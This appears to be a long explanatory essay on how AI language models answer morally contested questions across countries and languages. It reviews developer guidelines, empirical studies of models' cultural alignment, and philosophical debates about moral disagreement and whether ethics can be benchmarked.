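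### What developers ask of their models

OpenAI and Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, both publish rules relevant to contested questions. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, from October 2026, reorganises the company's rules around five values, including human agency. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), this means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes a passage warning against a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants". The model may point out consequences the user has overlooked, but it shouldn't treat its guess about what the user will choose as the user's decision. With Leila, it could mention that she might regret leaving her father, then let her choose.

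Older statements deal with disagreement more directly. When OpenAI revised the document in February 2025, it encouraged thoughtful answers to politically or culturally sensitive questions "without promoting any particular agenda". It also said that models should generally fulfil requests from any point on the opinion spectrum. Mowshowitz considers the new version philosophically similar to the old one, so these statements are probably still a fair guide. Together they are closest to Overton pluralism when a user asks an open question, and to steerable pluralism when a user asks for the case for one side.

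Anthropic's constitution for Claude, in the version published in January 2026, relies more on character and judgement than on rules, a contrast that Mowshowitz thinks has widened. On contested questions, though, it too is closest to Overton pluralism, with a steerable element. Claude is meant to give balanced information, avoid loaded terms, and generally not volunteer opinions on the most divisive issues, but also to avoid false balance where the evidence is clear. It should also be able to argue for positions it doesn't hold in terms that their supporters would accept, which is close to what OvertonBench measures by having people judge whether a reply represents them.

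Neither company's approach resembles distributional pluralism, in which a model picks its verdict by lottery. A rule about contested questions helps only if the model can tell which questions are contested, and Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples in OpenAI's document have obvious answers and so give little help with hard cases. Homosexuality is a hard case because Sweden and Nigeria are each nearly unanimous about it, in opposite directions. A model that goes by opinion in the user's own country would treat the question as nearly settled in both places, while one that goes by world opinion would present it as open in both.

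## What models do on questions that divide countries

A model can answer a question about homosexuality differently for a Swede and a Nigerian only if it has learned how opinion differs between their countries and uses that knowledge when it answers. Researchers have tested both abilities, as well as how models answer when the prompt names no country. Several results look contradictory, often because the studies tested models of very different sizes or scored them differently.

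### Whose values models resemble by default

*Cultural bias and cultural alignment of large language models* (Tao, Viberg and colleagues, 2024), the best-known early study, placed five of OpenAI's GPT models on the Inglehart–Welzel cultural map. The models' answers leaned towards the values of English-speaking and Protestant European countries. Newer models have since replaced those five. The map reduces each country to a single point, so it can't show whether a model placed near Sweden resembles Swedes in general or mainly graduates in Stockholm.

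Wightman, Bied and De Bie (2026), in *People Are Not Just Their Countries*, compared ten commercial models with individual people. Their human data came from the 2023–2024 round of the European Social Survey, which covers 50,116 respondents in 29 European countries and Israel. The models included GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek V4. Each received 47 questions on values and opinions in English, 20 times over, and the researchers kept its most common answer. For every respondent they then calculated

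closeness = average over the questions of (1 − |person's answer − model's answer| / number of options).

On average across the ten models, Swedes were closest to the models and Bulgarians furthest away. The difference was 0.09, or a little under half a step on a question with five options. Gaps by other characteristics were smaller. Protestants were about 0.05 closer to the models than Muslims were, people who felt comfortable on their income were 0.04 closer than those who felt the most strain, and women were 0.01 closer than men. People with more education and white-collar jobs were also closer than average.

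The differences between countries hardly changed when Wightman and colleagues reweighted the 30 national samples to have roughly the same mix of education, income, religion, age and other traits. For GPT-5.5, the standard deviation of the national averages fell from 0.0249 to 0.0241, and the largest relative fall for any model was about 15%. This suggests that Sweden doesn't come first simply because it has more of the kinds of people who resemble the models. A Bulgarian graduate, for example, is probably still further from these models than a Swedish graduate.

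Country alone explained 7% to 28% of the variation in how close individuals were to a model, depending on the model. This was at least as much as the 15 personal traits explained together. Country and traits combined explained 28% to 43%. These shares depend heavily on the questions. On the 21 Schwartz portraits, which describe what a person finds important, country explained much less for most models. This fits Fischer and Schwartz's finding that people in different countries largely agree on such priorities.

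The scores are less useful for ranking the models, because choosing midpoints can raise a model's score. If people spread evenly over five options, a model that always picks the middle one has an average closeness of 0.76, while a model that always picks an end has 0.60. Claude Opus 4.7 and Mistral's large model often chose midpoints and had the two highest scores (0.745 and 0.708, where the lowest was 0.581). Wightman and colleagues found that people's tendency to give extreme answers didn't explain the main differences between groups, so the order of the countries is more trustworthy than that of the models. They also dropped eight questions that at least one model wouldn't answer. Most were controversial or concerned particular institutions, so the comparison covers less of the most divisive material.

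### Whether models know how far countries differ

A model whose own answers resemble those of Swedes may still accurately predict what Nigerians think. *Do Large Language Models Understand Morality Across Cultures?* (Mohammadi, Meijer and colleagues, 2025) tested models' predictions for 55 countries on the World Values Survey's 19 items about whether actions are justifiable. For abortion, for example, it measured how much more probability a model gave to the statement that abortion in a named country is always justifiable than to the statement that it is never justifiable. It repeated this with four other pairs of words, such as "right" and "wrong", and averaged the results.

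The models rated the actions as much more acceptable than people did. On a scale from −1 (never justifiable) to 1 (always justifiable), the survey average was −0.58, while the five models' averages ranged from 0.10 to 0.47. The models also understated the differences between countries. The variance between countries, averaged over the topics, was 0.075 in the survey and between 0.004 and 0.021 in the models. Sex before marriage divided countries most, with a variance of 0.219, but no model's variance on it exceeded 0.014. Across topics, the models' variances had no significant correlation with the survey's, so they didn't indicate which topics divide countries.

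All five models were tiny by current standards: two versions of GPT-2 and small versions of OPT, BLOOM and Qwen, each with fewer than 0.8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). A difference between two log probabilities also has no natural unit, so the size of the models' variances depends partly on how the researchers put the scores on the survey's scale. This weakness doesn't affect the finding that the models failed to identify the divisive topics, because multiplying all of a model's scores by the same number leaves the correlation behind that finding unchanged.

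Stronger models did far better in a test by some of the same researchers. *EvalMORAAL* (Mohammadi, Giachanou and Bagheri, 2025) used the same 19 items and 55 countries with 20 models released between 2020 and 2025. It asked each model to recall the main norms on a topic in a country, reason step by step and give a score from −1 to 1. Averaged over five attempts, the scores of Claude 3 Opus correlated with the survey at 0.90, and those of GPT-4o and Gemini Pro at 0.89. The lowest correlation was 0.67, for o1-mini. Scoring the same models by token probabilities lowered the correlations by only 0.10 on average, so the scoring method matters less than the choice of model.

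A model's estimates can have a correlation of 0.9 with countries' average answers and still understate the differences between countries. Correlation measures whether two sets of numbers rise and fall together, not how far. If three countries average 2, 5 and 8 out of 10 on homosexuality and a model estimates 4.5, 5 and 5.5, the correlation is a perfect 1, even though the gap between the highest and lowest countries is six points in reality and one point in the estimates.

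*EvalMORAAL* also pooled all 1,045 combinations of country and topic, which lets knowledge of topics stand in for knowledge of countries. Suppose people in two countries rate taking bribes 2 and 2, abortion 6 and 4, and divorce 8 and 6. A model that ignores the country and answers 2, 5 and 7 for both would have a correlation of 0.93 with those six averages. In general, a model that knows every topic's world average and nothing about countries gets

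r = √(share of the total variance that lies between topics).

The survey data suggest that differences between topics can't fully explain the best models' results. For a model to reach a correlation of 0.90 from topics alone, 81% of the variance would have to lie between topics. The variance inside the average topic is 0.075, so the variance between topics would have to be about 0.32. No average can fall below −1 and the overall mean is −0.58, so at least one action would need a world average of 0.18 or higher. The highest average, for divorce, is only −0.15. Claude 3 Opus therefore very probably knew something about countries as well, though less than a correlation of 0.90 implies.

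Eriksson and colleagues compared models with people in 90 societies and found correlations of only 0.23 to 0.33 for differences across societies. Their items were also harder, because they were about everyday behaviour in particular situations. Models can be trained on a great deal of text about Nigerian attitudes to homosexuality, but probably much less about what Nigerians think of singing in a library.

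For the three models with the highest correlations, the average error was 0.31 on homosexuality (about 1.4 points on the survey's ten-point scale) and 0.41 on political violence (1.8 points). These errors are large for a benchmark meant to tell neighbouring countries apart.

Mohammadi, Giachanou and Bagheri also report an average correlation of 0.82 for Western regions and 0.61 for the rest of the world. The models probably are less accurate outside the West, but the correlation may exaggerate the gap. In countries where people condemn nearly everything on the list, the national averages lie close together, so an error of one point lowers the correlation more than it would in a country whose averages run from 2 to 8. Reporting the average error for each region would distinguish between the two explanations.

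### What naming a country changes

A model's knowledge of a country is useful only if the prompt brings it out. In *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026) compared three ways of doing this. They gave 101 World Values Survey questions to GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B for 13 pairs of language and country, such as Arabic and Jordan. Every prompt was in the local language. One version named no country. The other three said that the user came from the country, told the model to answer as if it came from there, or asked how someone from there would answer.

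The distance between an answer and the survey runs from 0 to 1. The table shows how much each prompt reduced the model's distance from the survey compared with the plain English question, so a negative number means the distance grew.

| Prompt | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Qwen3-235B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local language only | −0.005 | −0.010 | 0.012 | −0.034 |
| User is from the country | 0.007 | 0.018 | 0.038 | −0.007 |
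| Answer as if from the country | 0.031 | 0.019 | 0.059 | 0.020 |
| Predict how someone from there would answer | 0.073 | 0.019 | 0.075 | 0.034 |
| Distance left after the prediction prompt | 0.270 | 0.293 | 0.291 | 0.283 |

Of the three country prompts, asking for a prediction worked best for every model except Claude, for which all three worked nearly equally well. But it reduced the original distance by only about a fifth for GPT-5.4 and Gemini, a tenth for Qwen and a sixteenth for Claude. Claude was the closest of the four models without a country prompt and the furthest away with the prediction prompt, so benchmarks of default and steered answers would rank these models differently.

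Poor knowledge explains only part of the remaining distance. The 21,008 responses work out to one per question, prompt, model and language–country pair, so the score compares a single answer with a whole country's distribution. If a country splits 60–40 on a yes-or-no question, even a model that knows the exact split is off by at least 0.40 when it has to give one answer, and switching from the minority answer to the majority one gains only 0.20. Asking each model what percentage of people would choose each option could have separated poor knowledge from the limits of a single answer.

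The wording of the prompts may also have made the predictions less accurate. Every prompt ended by telling the model to choose the option closest to its own view if it was unsure, which makes little sense when the question is what a Jordanian would say.

Telling the model that the user comes from Jordan is closest to what happens in an ordinary conversation, and it had a small, uneven effect. Answers moved by 0.15 to 0.17 on average but got at most 0.04 closer to the survey results, so much of the movement was in the wrong direction or went too far. Some of it may also be random, since Nguyen and Ahmad found that prompt wording and sampling alone can shift answers considerably. In an audit of ten dilemmas, Jeripity Venkata likewise found that naming the user's country made advice more collectivist, but the audit's anchors are flawed, so it can't show whether the advice moved closer to local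 opinion.

Country prompts helped most where national opinion differed sharply from the models' default answers. With the prediction prompt, GPT-5.4 gained an average of 0.114 in Egypt, Jordan and Morocco, compared with 0.025 in the United States and 0.010 in Great Britain. Qwen's answers moved further from public opinion in Great Britain, Canada and the United States. Wedgwood and colleagues suggest that models handle large, familiar contrasts better than small differences between similar countries.

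Results by topic show the same pattern. GPT-5.4 gained 0.187 on religion and science, but 0.076 on morality and worldview. On trust in institutions, it missed the unusually high trust that Chinese respondents report and exaggerated the trust of Indians. A model's overall score can improve because it has learned that Jordanians are religious, without improving much on euthanasia. Models can also exaggerate familiar contrasts. In GlobalOpinionQA, Anthropic's model overstated Russian disapproval of sex outside marriage.

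A model built for a region isn't necessarily better at predicting opinion there. When asked for a prediction, the answers of Jais-2-8B, an Arabic-oriented model, moved 0.022 further from Arab opinion, while those of all four general models moved closer. Jais-2-8B is much smaller than the strongest general models, so this doesn't show that regional training is useless.

### Closer answers with less variety

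Developers can also train a model on survey answers instead of prompting it. Zhang, Xu and Zhang (2026), in *Aligned but Flattened*, tested how this affects the variety of the model's answers. They trained six open models with 4 to 9 billion parameters on World Values Survey responses from 14 countries. The models then answered 31 questions as 80 people per country, each described by nationality, region, sex, age, class, education and marital status.

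The researchers scored agreement with the real respondents from 0 to 100. They defined diversity as the average difference between the answers of people from different countries, also out of 100. Training raised agreement by 1.7 to 11.9 points but reduced diversity for every model.

| | Diversity between countries | Options used per question |
|---|---|---|
| Real respondents | 37.9 | 3.6 |
| Models before training | 17.5–31.2 | 2.1–2.7 |
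| Models after training | 0.5–10.6 | 1.1–1.7 |

After training, most models gave almost everybody the same answer. One question asked how much respondents trust people of another nationality. Of the real respondents, 54% trusted them "somewhat", but nearly all the trained models answered "do not trust very much" every time. Always answering "somewhat" would have been closer to people's answers on average.

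This explains how a model can come closer to a population by the usual score while representing it less accurately. If a description leaves a person's answer uncertain, a model scores well by predicting the most common answer, or one near the middle, for everyone who fits the description. Real people who fit it will still disagree. The diversity of real respondents, 37.9, is therefore a slightly unfair target for a model that gives one best guess per person, because it includes personal differences that age, class and nationality don't predict. But the best guess should still differ between a Nigerian and a New Zealander, and after training it hardly did.

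The loss of diversity came from the extra training, not from naming a country, but even before training the models' answers varied less than people's. Russo and colleagues similarly found that models' answers to everyday dilemmas were much too uniform on the cases that divided readers. Zhang and colleagues used only small models and one training method, so a method that rewards matching the whole distribution of people's answers, as Jo's did for American polls, might avoid the problem.

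Training also raised agreement for some people but lowered it for others. For one Nigerian persona, a Qwen model's agreement fell from 51.5 to 37.6. In *Can Persona-Prompted LLMs Emulate Subgroup Values?*, Tan, Liu and colleagues (2026) found a comparable problem within a single country. They used the World Values Survey's 2,012 respondents in Singapore to find the most common answer to each of 214 questions in each of 98 subgroups, such as Chinese Buddhists or women aged 25 to 34.

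GPT-4.1 predicted a subgroup's most common answer correctly 57.4% of the time. For comparison, always choosing Singapore's overall most common answer would be correct on the 49 questions (23%) where every subgroup had the same favourite, and on many of the others. Training smaller models on some subgroups improved their accuracy on new combinations, such as age with religion, by 17.4% on average. But models were already better at imitating young, male, Chinese and Christian Singaporeans before training, and training widened the gap between subgroups on measures that account for how far off an answer is.

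Subgroups in Singapore differed most on religious questions and much less on ethical ones when compared only by each group's most common answer. This comparison may understate moral disagreement, because a large minority within a group can choose a different answer. A benchmark for contested scenarios would need the percentage of each subgroup that chose each answer. Tan and colleagues allowed samples of as few as 30 people, which are too small to estimate these percentages well.

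### Whether a language carries its speakers' values

Users rarely state their nationality, and writing in their own language seems to do little to bring a model's answers closer to the views of its other speakers. The language-only prompts of Wedgwood and colleagues brought only Gemini closer to people interviewed in the same language, and only slightly. Anthropic's GlobalOpinionQA experiment found no such match in Russian, Chinese or Turkish in 2023. These results are evidence against models absorbing the values in each language's text, so an Arabic speaker may not get answers closer to Arab opinion just by writing in Arabic.

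Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli (2026), in *Multilingual large language models and cultural diversity*, tested many more languages but only one model, GPT-4o-mini. They asked it 13 questions about how justifiable certain actions are, using the original wording of the World Values Survey and the European Values Study, ten times in each language. For countries with several survey languages, they weighted the model's answers by the share of interviews conducted in each language.

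The answers varied by language but matched public opinion best in English-speaking and Western European countries. The pattern also depended on the topic:

- On bribes, tax cheating, fare dodging and false benefit claims, the model condemned the act in almost every language, more strictly than people do.
- On homosexuality, abortion, divorce, euthanasia and casual sex, its answers stayed within the range typical of rich Western countries.
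- On the death penalty, suicide and prostitution, it was more accepting than people outside the West.
- On political violence, its answers varied more between countries than people's do, and were generally more permissive.

The same model understated differences between countries on sexuality and exaggerated them on political violence. A study of sexuality alone would have reached the opposite conclusion from a study of political violence alone.

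Vicario and colleagues contradict themselves on whether the model errs toward strictness or permissiveness on sexuality and bioethics. In one passage, they describe it as stricter than people outside the West. But in their discussion, they note that Westerners accept these acts more than others do, which would make answers in the Western range more permissive than opinion elsewhere. The permissive reading fits the rest of their results better.

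Some of the similarity also comes from the method itself. It uses the model's Spanish answers for Mexico, Peru and Argentina, so the model's positions for those countries can't differ, and it uses almost the same answers for Spain. In Kenya, 86% of interviews were in English, so the model's "Kenyan" position consists mostly of the answers it gives for Britain. This makes its positions for Western and non-Western countries more similar, whatever it has learned about Kenyans. A fairer test of language would compare only countries that don't share a language.

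*One Model, Many Morals* (Farid, Lin and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 open models in six languages, using dilemmas instead of survey items. Native speakers of each language supplied the answers for one of its four datasets. On that dataset, the models matched the majority answer best in English, scoring 0.75 out of 1. They scored between 0.57 and 0.63 in Russian, Chinese and Spanish, 0.47 in Arabic and 0.32 in Hindi. On a dataset of Chinese origin, the models did best in Russian (0.51), with English, Chinese and Spanish close behind. Asking in the language of the people who wrote the answers therefore gave no special advantage outside English.

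Low scores in Hindi could mean that the models reason from foreign values or that they understand Hindi poorly. Marking against a single majority answer makes the scores even harder to interpret. Farid and colleagues looked for more direct evidence by testing whether the moral values of the people who judged each dilemma predicted the models' choices. They found few links, which were inconsistent, and none in Arabic, Chinese or Hindi. However, the models were judging for themselves, not on those people's behalf, so there was little reason to expect a strong link.

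In *Clash of Languages*, Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues (2026) found a large effect of language, which seems to conflict with the weak effects above. They asked 11 models in 16 languages to write supporting, opposing and neutral passages about 14 political topics, such as immigration and gender. They then measured where each model's neutral passages fell between its own arguments for the two sides. Language accounted for 62% of the systematic variation in that position, and the choice of model for 12%.

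The results are compatible because Amayuelas and colleagues measured how much language changes a text, while Wedgwood and colleagues measured whether the change brings an answer closer to those of people who speak the language. In the second study's data, changing only the language also moved the answers by 0.11 to 0.14 on average, but mostly not closer to the survey. The 62% also refers only to the systematic variation, which was 12% of the total. The other 88% came from differences between passages on the same topic in the same language, so the wording of a single request can matter more than its language.

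Amayuelas and colleagues compared the neutral points with World Values Survey results on 11 of the topics and found no significant correlation. But with only 16 languages, any one correlation had to reach nearly 0.7 to be significant after their correction for multiple tests, so they could easily have missed a moderate one. The languages also don't group by culture in any obvious way. Spanish and Russian were the most similar pair, and Hindi resembled Swahili.

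Translation may account for part of the language effect. A model translated each short phrase in the prompts only once. Within one language, replacing a word such as "about" with "regarding" moved the neutral point by 0.16, compared with 0.28 for changing the language and 0.09 for changing the model. Repeating the test with a second set of translations by native speakers would show how much of the remaining difference comes from the language itself.

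## What measured disagreement can and cannot show about ethics

A model could match the answers of every country in the World Values Survey and still give bad moral advice. Pew's polls show that Swedes and Nigerians disagree about homosexuality. These polls measure opinion, so any conclusion about the morality of homosexuality, or about what a model should tell a user who asks about it, needs a further premise linking what people approve of to what is right.

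### Whether a benchmark can measure ethics

LaCroix and Luccioni (2022) argue in *Metaethical Perspectives on 'Benchmarking' AI Ethics* that nobody can benchmark how ethical a system is. They reason that a benchmark compares a model's outputs with a ground truth, so a benchmark for ethics would need moral facts, and its designers would need a way of knowing them.

Philosophers disagree about whether there are moral facts. Moral realists believe that "murder is wrong" is true whatever anyone thinks. Emotivists take the sentence to express a feeling, so it is neither true nor false. Error theorists think it is a factual claim that fails because there are no moral facts. LaCroix and Luccioni take no side, but they object that researchers who claim to have measured a model's ethics have assumed that the realists are right.

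They add that even if the realists are right, such a test would fail because no dataset covers the world's endless rare situations. This is less convincing, since examiners learn something from a driving test even though it covers few of the situations a driver will meet. Rare situations are a good reason not to certify a model as ethical after one test, but they don't justify giving up on testing.

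Survey data make it easy to confuse opinion with ethics. The Moral Machine recorded what players said a car should do, but it doesn't follow that a car should do it. LaCroix points out in *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines* that three of the project's researchers soon proposed automating such decisions by adding up people's opinions. A carmaker could then advertise its cars as ethical because they make the same choices as the players.

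LaCroix also objects to using moral dilemmas as test questions. The philosopher Philippa Foot introduced the trolley problem in 1967 while discussing abortion. Philosophers compare cases such as diverting the trolley and pushing a man in front of it to find a principle that explains why people judge them differently. Foot suggested that duties not to harm usually outweigh duties to help. Such comparisons support only the conditional conclusion that, if people's intuitions differ in this way, the principle may explain why. LaCroix concludes that dilemmas have no right answer by design, so marking a model on its verdict is a category mistake.

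That goes too far. LaCroix concedes in a footnote that dilemmas could serve as tests if philosophers had established that a theory such as utilitarianism is correct. Under a simple version of utilitarianism, pushing the man is right. So dilemmas fail as tests because nobody has settled which theory is correct, not because of how they are designed. Many contested scenarios aren't dilemmas in this sense anyway, because people on both sides often find the answer obvious.

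A benchmark can avoid LaCroix and Luccioni's objection by describing a model's values without grading them. Reporting that a model's answers are closer to those of Swedes than to those of Bulgarians requires no moral facts. LaCroix accepts this but replies that researchers often measure opinion and present the result as a measure of ethics. LaCroix and Luccioni therefore suggest a standard wording, "model M aligns with the set of values V in context C". A careful report might say that a model's English-language advice on 300 family scenarios comes within 20 percentage points of the verdicts of 1,200 Nigerian adults. Readers can then see whose values V are, but they still have to decide whether the model should have those values.

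A benchmark can also rule some answers out without naming a single right one, as Snoswell and colleagues propose. It could accept either choice in the arranged marriage scenario but reject the view that the father may lock up his son. Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025), in *Discerning What Matters*, also want tests to assess more than verdicts. They criticise earlier tests for using ready-made scenarios that highlight the morally important features, and for not properly checking whether a model notices that it needs more information. A model that tells Leila, the nurse, to move abroad without asking whether her father's carer is reliable has made a mistake, even if moving turns out to be the right choice.

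A sceptic can rightly reply that calling an answer "unreasonable" is a moral judgement too. But it is a more modest one, because the designer only has to show that some answers are worse than others. That doesn't require a complete ranking, or a belief in moral facts that hold whatever people think.

### The argument from disagreement

Some philosophers treat moral disagreement as evidence that there are no moral facts. If they are right, a survey that finds deep division provides evidence about ethics.

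The philosopher John Mackie published the best-known version of this argument in 1977. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Disagreement* (2021), he started from the variety of moral codes across societies, periods and classes. He attributed scientific disagreement to a lack of evidence, but thought moral codes vary because people live differently. For example, he thought people approve of monogamy because they live monogamously, not the other way round. He found this explanation more plausible than that most societies have a badly distorted view of objective values.

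But Mackie's explanation is compatible with the existence of moral facts. People could get their approval of monogamy from their way of life, and monogamy could still be objectively right or wrong. The argument needs a link between moral facts and agreement:

1. If there are moral facts that people can know, people in good conditions for judging will tend to agree about them.
2. Much moral disagreement would persist even in good conditions.
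3. So there are no moral facts, or people can't know them.

Conditions are good in this sense when people know the relevant non-moral facts, reason well, are impartial and have thought about the question. Realists usually deny that much disagreement would persist in those conditions, and they explain actual disagreement in several ways. Two societies may accept the same basic principle but live in different circumstances, so that polygamy is acceptable in one and not the other. People may disagree about the death penalty because they disagree about its effects. Self-interest can make people resist a moral view that condemns what they want to do. Derek Parfit added that secular moral reasoning has a short history, so it is too early to give up hope of agreement.

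Realists can also accept that some moral questions have no determinate answer. Enoch, in *How Is Moral Disagreement a Problem for Realism*, says that realism claims only that some moral truths are objective. This reply is more plausible for borderline cases than for the fiercest disputes. If the abortion question had no answer, one would expect some well-informed people to notice and stop holding firm views on it.

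A value survey can't show whether people would still disagree if they knew the facts, were impartial and had thought about the question for more than a few seconds. Interviewers don't check whether respondents meet these conditions.

Disagreement might still be a reason for humility. The philosopher Sarah McGrath argues that your moral belief isn't knowledge if another person denies it and you have no more reason to think that person mistaken than yourself. Her argument doesn't assume ideal conditions, and it leaves open whether moral facts exist. It suggests that a model should be less confident on questions that divide people who are equally well placed to judge. But a survey that counts the people on each side doesn't show how well placed they are to judge. Some philosophers also deny that you should lose confidence merely because an equally capable person disagrees with you.

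### What cross-cultural evidence could settle

The philosophers John Doris and Alexandra Plakias looked for real disagreements that the realists' explanations don't fit. *Moral Realism, Moral Disagreement, and Moral Psychology* (Fitzpatrick, 2014) describes two of their examples. One comes from research on white Americans, which found that Southerners were more likely than Northerners to call it "extremely justified" for a man to answer an insult with violence. Researchers also sent employers letters from fictitious job applicants. Southern employers were more sympathetic to a man who had accidentally killed someone in a brawl over his fiancée than to a man who had stolen a car when his family was desperate for money. Northern employers showed no such difference.

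In the other example, a murder takes place in a town with a history of ethnic violence, and many people will die in riots unless the authorities punish someone immediately. The authorities don't know who the murderer is, so they frame an innocent man. American students tended to say this was wrong, while Chinese students tended to say it was right and held the townspeople responsible for the man's punishment. The two groups gave similar answers to factual questions, such as whether the man would suffer and whether the riots would have caused suffering.

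In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Psychology*, Doris and colleagues test the realists' explanations against the example of Southern honour. Southerners seem willing to apply their code to everyone in the same position, so partiality is an unlikely explanation. Both sides presumably agree on what counts as an insult, and there is no evidence that Southerners reason badly. Doris and colleagues tentatively conclude that this disagreement might well persist in good conditions. Smyth (2021) goes further, arguing that differences in non-moral beliefs almost never explain away the kind of disagreement that should worry realists.

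Another possible explanation, from Fitzpatrick, is that the American and Chinese students disagree because neither group has done much moral inquiry. For many realists, this means revising principles and verdicts on particular cases until the two fit together. People seldom do this, and they make most moral judgements quickly and intuitively. Fitzpatrick also notes that both groups seem to value individual liberty and social harmony, but differ over how to balance them.

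He may be right, but the studies don't show that reflection would bring the students closer together. In a better experiment, people on both sides would get the same facts, apply their rule to themselves, hear objections, and then give their verdicts again. The result would favor the realists' explanation if the gap closed, and Doris and Plakias if it remained. Neither result would be final, because philosophers disagree about how much reflection is enough, and a closed gap might only mean that one group had given in to the other.

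### Stipulating the facts

Benchmark designers can do part of this by stating the disputed facts in the scenario. Suppose 62% of people in country A and 42% in country B support executing a murderer. Some of that 20-point gap may come from different beliefs about whether executions deter murder. The designer writes one version of the scenario in which they do and another in which they don't, and also asks people what they believe. Let b be the share who believe in deterrence, s₁ the support when the scenario says executions deter murder, and s₀ the support when it says they don't. Then

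support with the facts left open = b · s₁ + (1 − b) · s₀.

This assumes that people who already believe in deterrence answer as the whole sample does when told that it works, and that people who don't believe in it answer as the whole sample does when told that it doesn't. The same 20-point gap can then have two different causes.

| | A, if the gap is factual | B, if the gap is factual | A, if the gap is moral | B, if the gap is moral |
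|---|---|---|---|---|
| Believe that executions deter murder | 80% | 30% | 50% | 50% |
| Support when the scenario says they do | 70% | 70% | 72% | 52% |
| Support when the scenario says they don't | 30% | 30% | 52% | 32% |
| Support with the facts left open | 62% | 42% | 62% | 42% |

If the gap is factual, it disappears once the scenario fixes the facts, but if it is moral, it stays at 20 points in both versions. A survey that asked only whether people support the execution couldn't show which kind of gap it was.

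Designers can give models the same versions. If people in A and B disagree because their factual beliefs differ, but a model still predicts more support in A when the scenario specifies the facts, the model has mistaken a difference in beliefs for a difference in values.

This method has limits. Some readers will ignore a stipulation they find hard to believe. Words such as "insult" mix description with judgement, so an author can't always state the facts neutrally. Stipulating whether a fetus is a person, or what God commands, takes a side in the moral dispute. People who agree on the facts a researcher asks about can also disagree on others. The students in the riot study, for example, might have disagreed about whether the truth would come out and destroy trust in the courts.

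### Where deference to national opinion fails

Even if a disagreement is purely moral, a model shouldn't necessarily defer to national opinion about it. Respondents to the World Values Survey say whether it is justifiable for a man to beat his wife. Suppose that 60% of people in some country say it can be. A benchmark that takes the national majority as its answer key would mark a model wrong for condemning the beating. A benchmark based on distributional pluralism would give full marks only to a model that approves 60% of the time. An Overton benchmark would penalise a model for omitting the view that it can be justifiable, if the benchmark's designer counts every widely held view as reasonable. A statistical rule for selecting contested items would not prevent these results, because this item would easily qualify as contested.

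The same figures are useful if the model only has to predict them. A charity that runs shelters may need to know how many people in a region think a husband is entitled to hit his wife, and a model that gives a figure of 60% has described opinion there correctly. The harm starts when a developer rewards the model for giving advice that matches the survey.

Some local wives also reject the majority's answer, so a designer who rejects it is not necessarily imposing foreign values. Although the wife is the one who gets hurt, a survey gives her answer the same weight as her husband's.

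Designers therefore need another way to decide which disagreements deserve deference. According to John Rawls's idea of reasonable pluralism, people who reason well and in good faith will still disagree about moral questions, because the evidence is complex and people with different experiences weigh it differently. But Rawls calls people reasonable only if they are willing to live with others on fair terms, as free and equal citizens. Approval of wife-beating fails this test however many people share it, because it denies the wife equal standing.

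Rawls developed this idea for citizens of a liberal democracy. Under the related principle of public reason, government coercion is legitimate only if the government can justify it by principles that all citizens could reasonably accept, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. A chatbot that gives advice doesn't coerce anyone, so it isn't obvious that the same standard applies. People who reject equality between the sexes will also reject a test that starts from it. When Rawls later wrote about relations between countries, he was willing to tolerate some non-liberal societies, provided they respected a short list of human rights.

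Human rights have the advantage that most governments at least claim to accept them. The Universal Declaration of 1948 protects everyone's security of person and allows marriage only with the free and full consent of both spouses. These rights rule out the beating and the father locking up his son. They leave open whether the son should agree to the marriage and whether Leila should take the job, so people can still disagree within those limits. The Declaration is less help on homosexuality because it doesn't mention sexual orientation and governments dispute what it implies. A person can also respect a gay neighbour's rights and still think homosexuality is wrong.

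A panel of experts could instead write a range of acceptable answers for each scenario. Experts can address details that no declaration covers, but they bring their own assumptions, as with *MOREBENCH*'s criteria.

In public deliberation, a random sample of residents hears evidence, discusses the scenario and then votes. This can correct factual mistakes, and participants have to defend their views to the people those views affect. But a wife may not feel free to contradict her husband's friends, and the group could still approve of the beating.

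| Standard | Whose authority it relies on | Verdict on a beating that 60% approve of | Verdict on Leila's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| National majority | The larger camp in a survey | Acceptable | Whatever the majority prefers |
| Reasonable pluralism | A philosophical theory of fairness between equals | Unacceptable | Either choice is reasonable |
| Human rights | The governments that adopted the texts and the bodies that interpret them | Unacceptable | Either choice is allowed |
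| Range of acceptable answers | The experts who set the range | Almost certainly unacceptable | Probably either |
| Public deliberation | The participants, and the organisers who choose the evidence | Depends on the group | Depends on the group |

A designer can combine these standards. Human rights are a good outer limit because they are public and the designer didn't invent them. Within that limit, people in each country who have deliberated could help decide which answers a model should treat as reasonable.

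### Testing competence instead of verdicts

Haas and colleagues, from Google DeepMind and several universities, proposed a different kind of test in *Nature* in February 2026, which the philosopher Joshua May, one of the group, explained to the University of Alabama at Birmingham's news service (UAB Reporter, 2026). They distinguish moral performance, which is giving appropriate answers, from moral competence, which is giving them on the basis of morally relevant considerations. A model that has learned from published dilemmas and commentary on them may perform well without being competent.

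They therefore want new questions that models can't have seen in training. Researchers should put each question in several wordings and formats, and vary both the details that matter morally and those that don't. For example, lying to a spouse is usually more acceptable if it protects a surprise party, but the day of the week makes no difference.

Machidon and colleagues found a weakness in models that this kind of test might detect. When someone gives a weak excuse for neglecting a duty, people often classify the excuse as irrelevant to the duty. Models tend to classify the surrounding situation as morally wrong, without identifying how the excuse relates to the duty.

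Testing competence doesn't require an answer key of verdicts, but it does require deciding which details are relevant, and people disagree about that too. Some would say that Leila's duty to her father is greater because she is a daughter, and others that her sex is irrelevant. Haas and colleagues acknowledge that morality varies across cultures and suggest that a global initiative may have to develop culturally specific tests of competence.

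Such tests would be fairer to models that reason well within a tradition their developers don't share. But they could bring back the problem of deference. If a local test listed a wife's disobedience as a relevant reason for beating her, a model would score higher for considering it. The test would still need a limit that doesn't depend on local opinion.

### Countries and their dissenters

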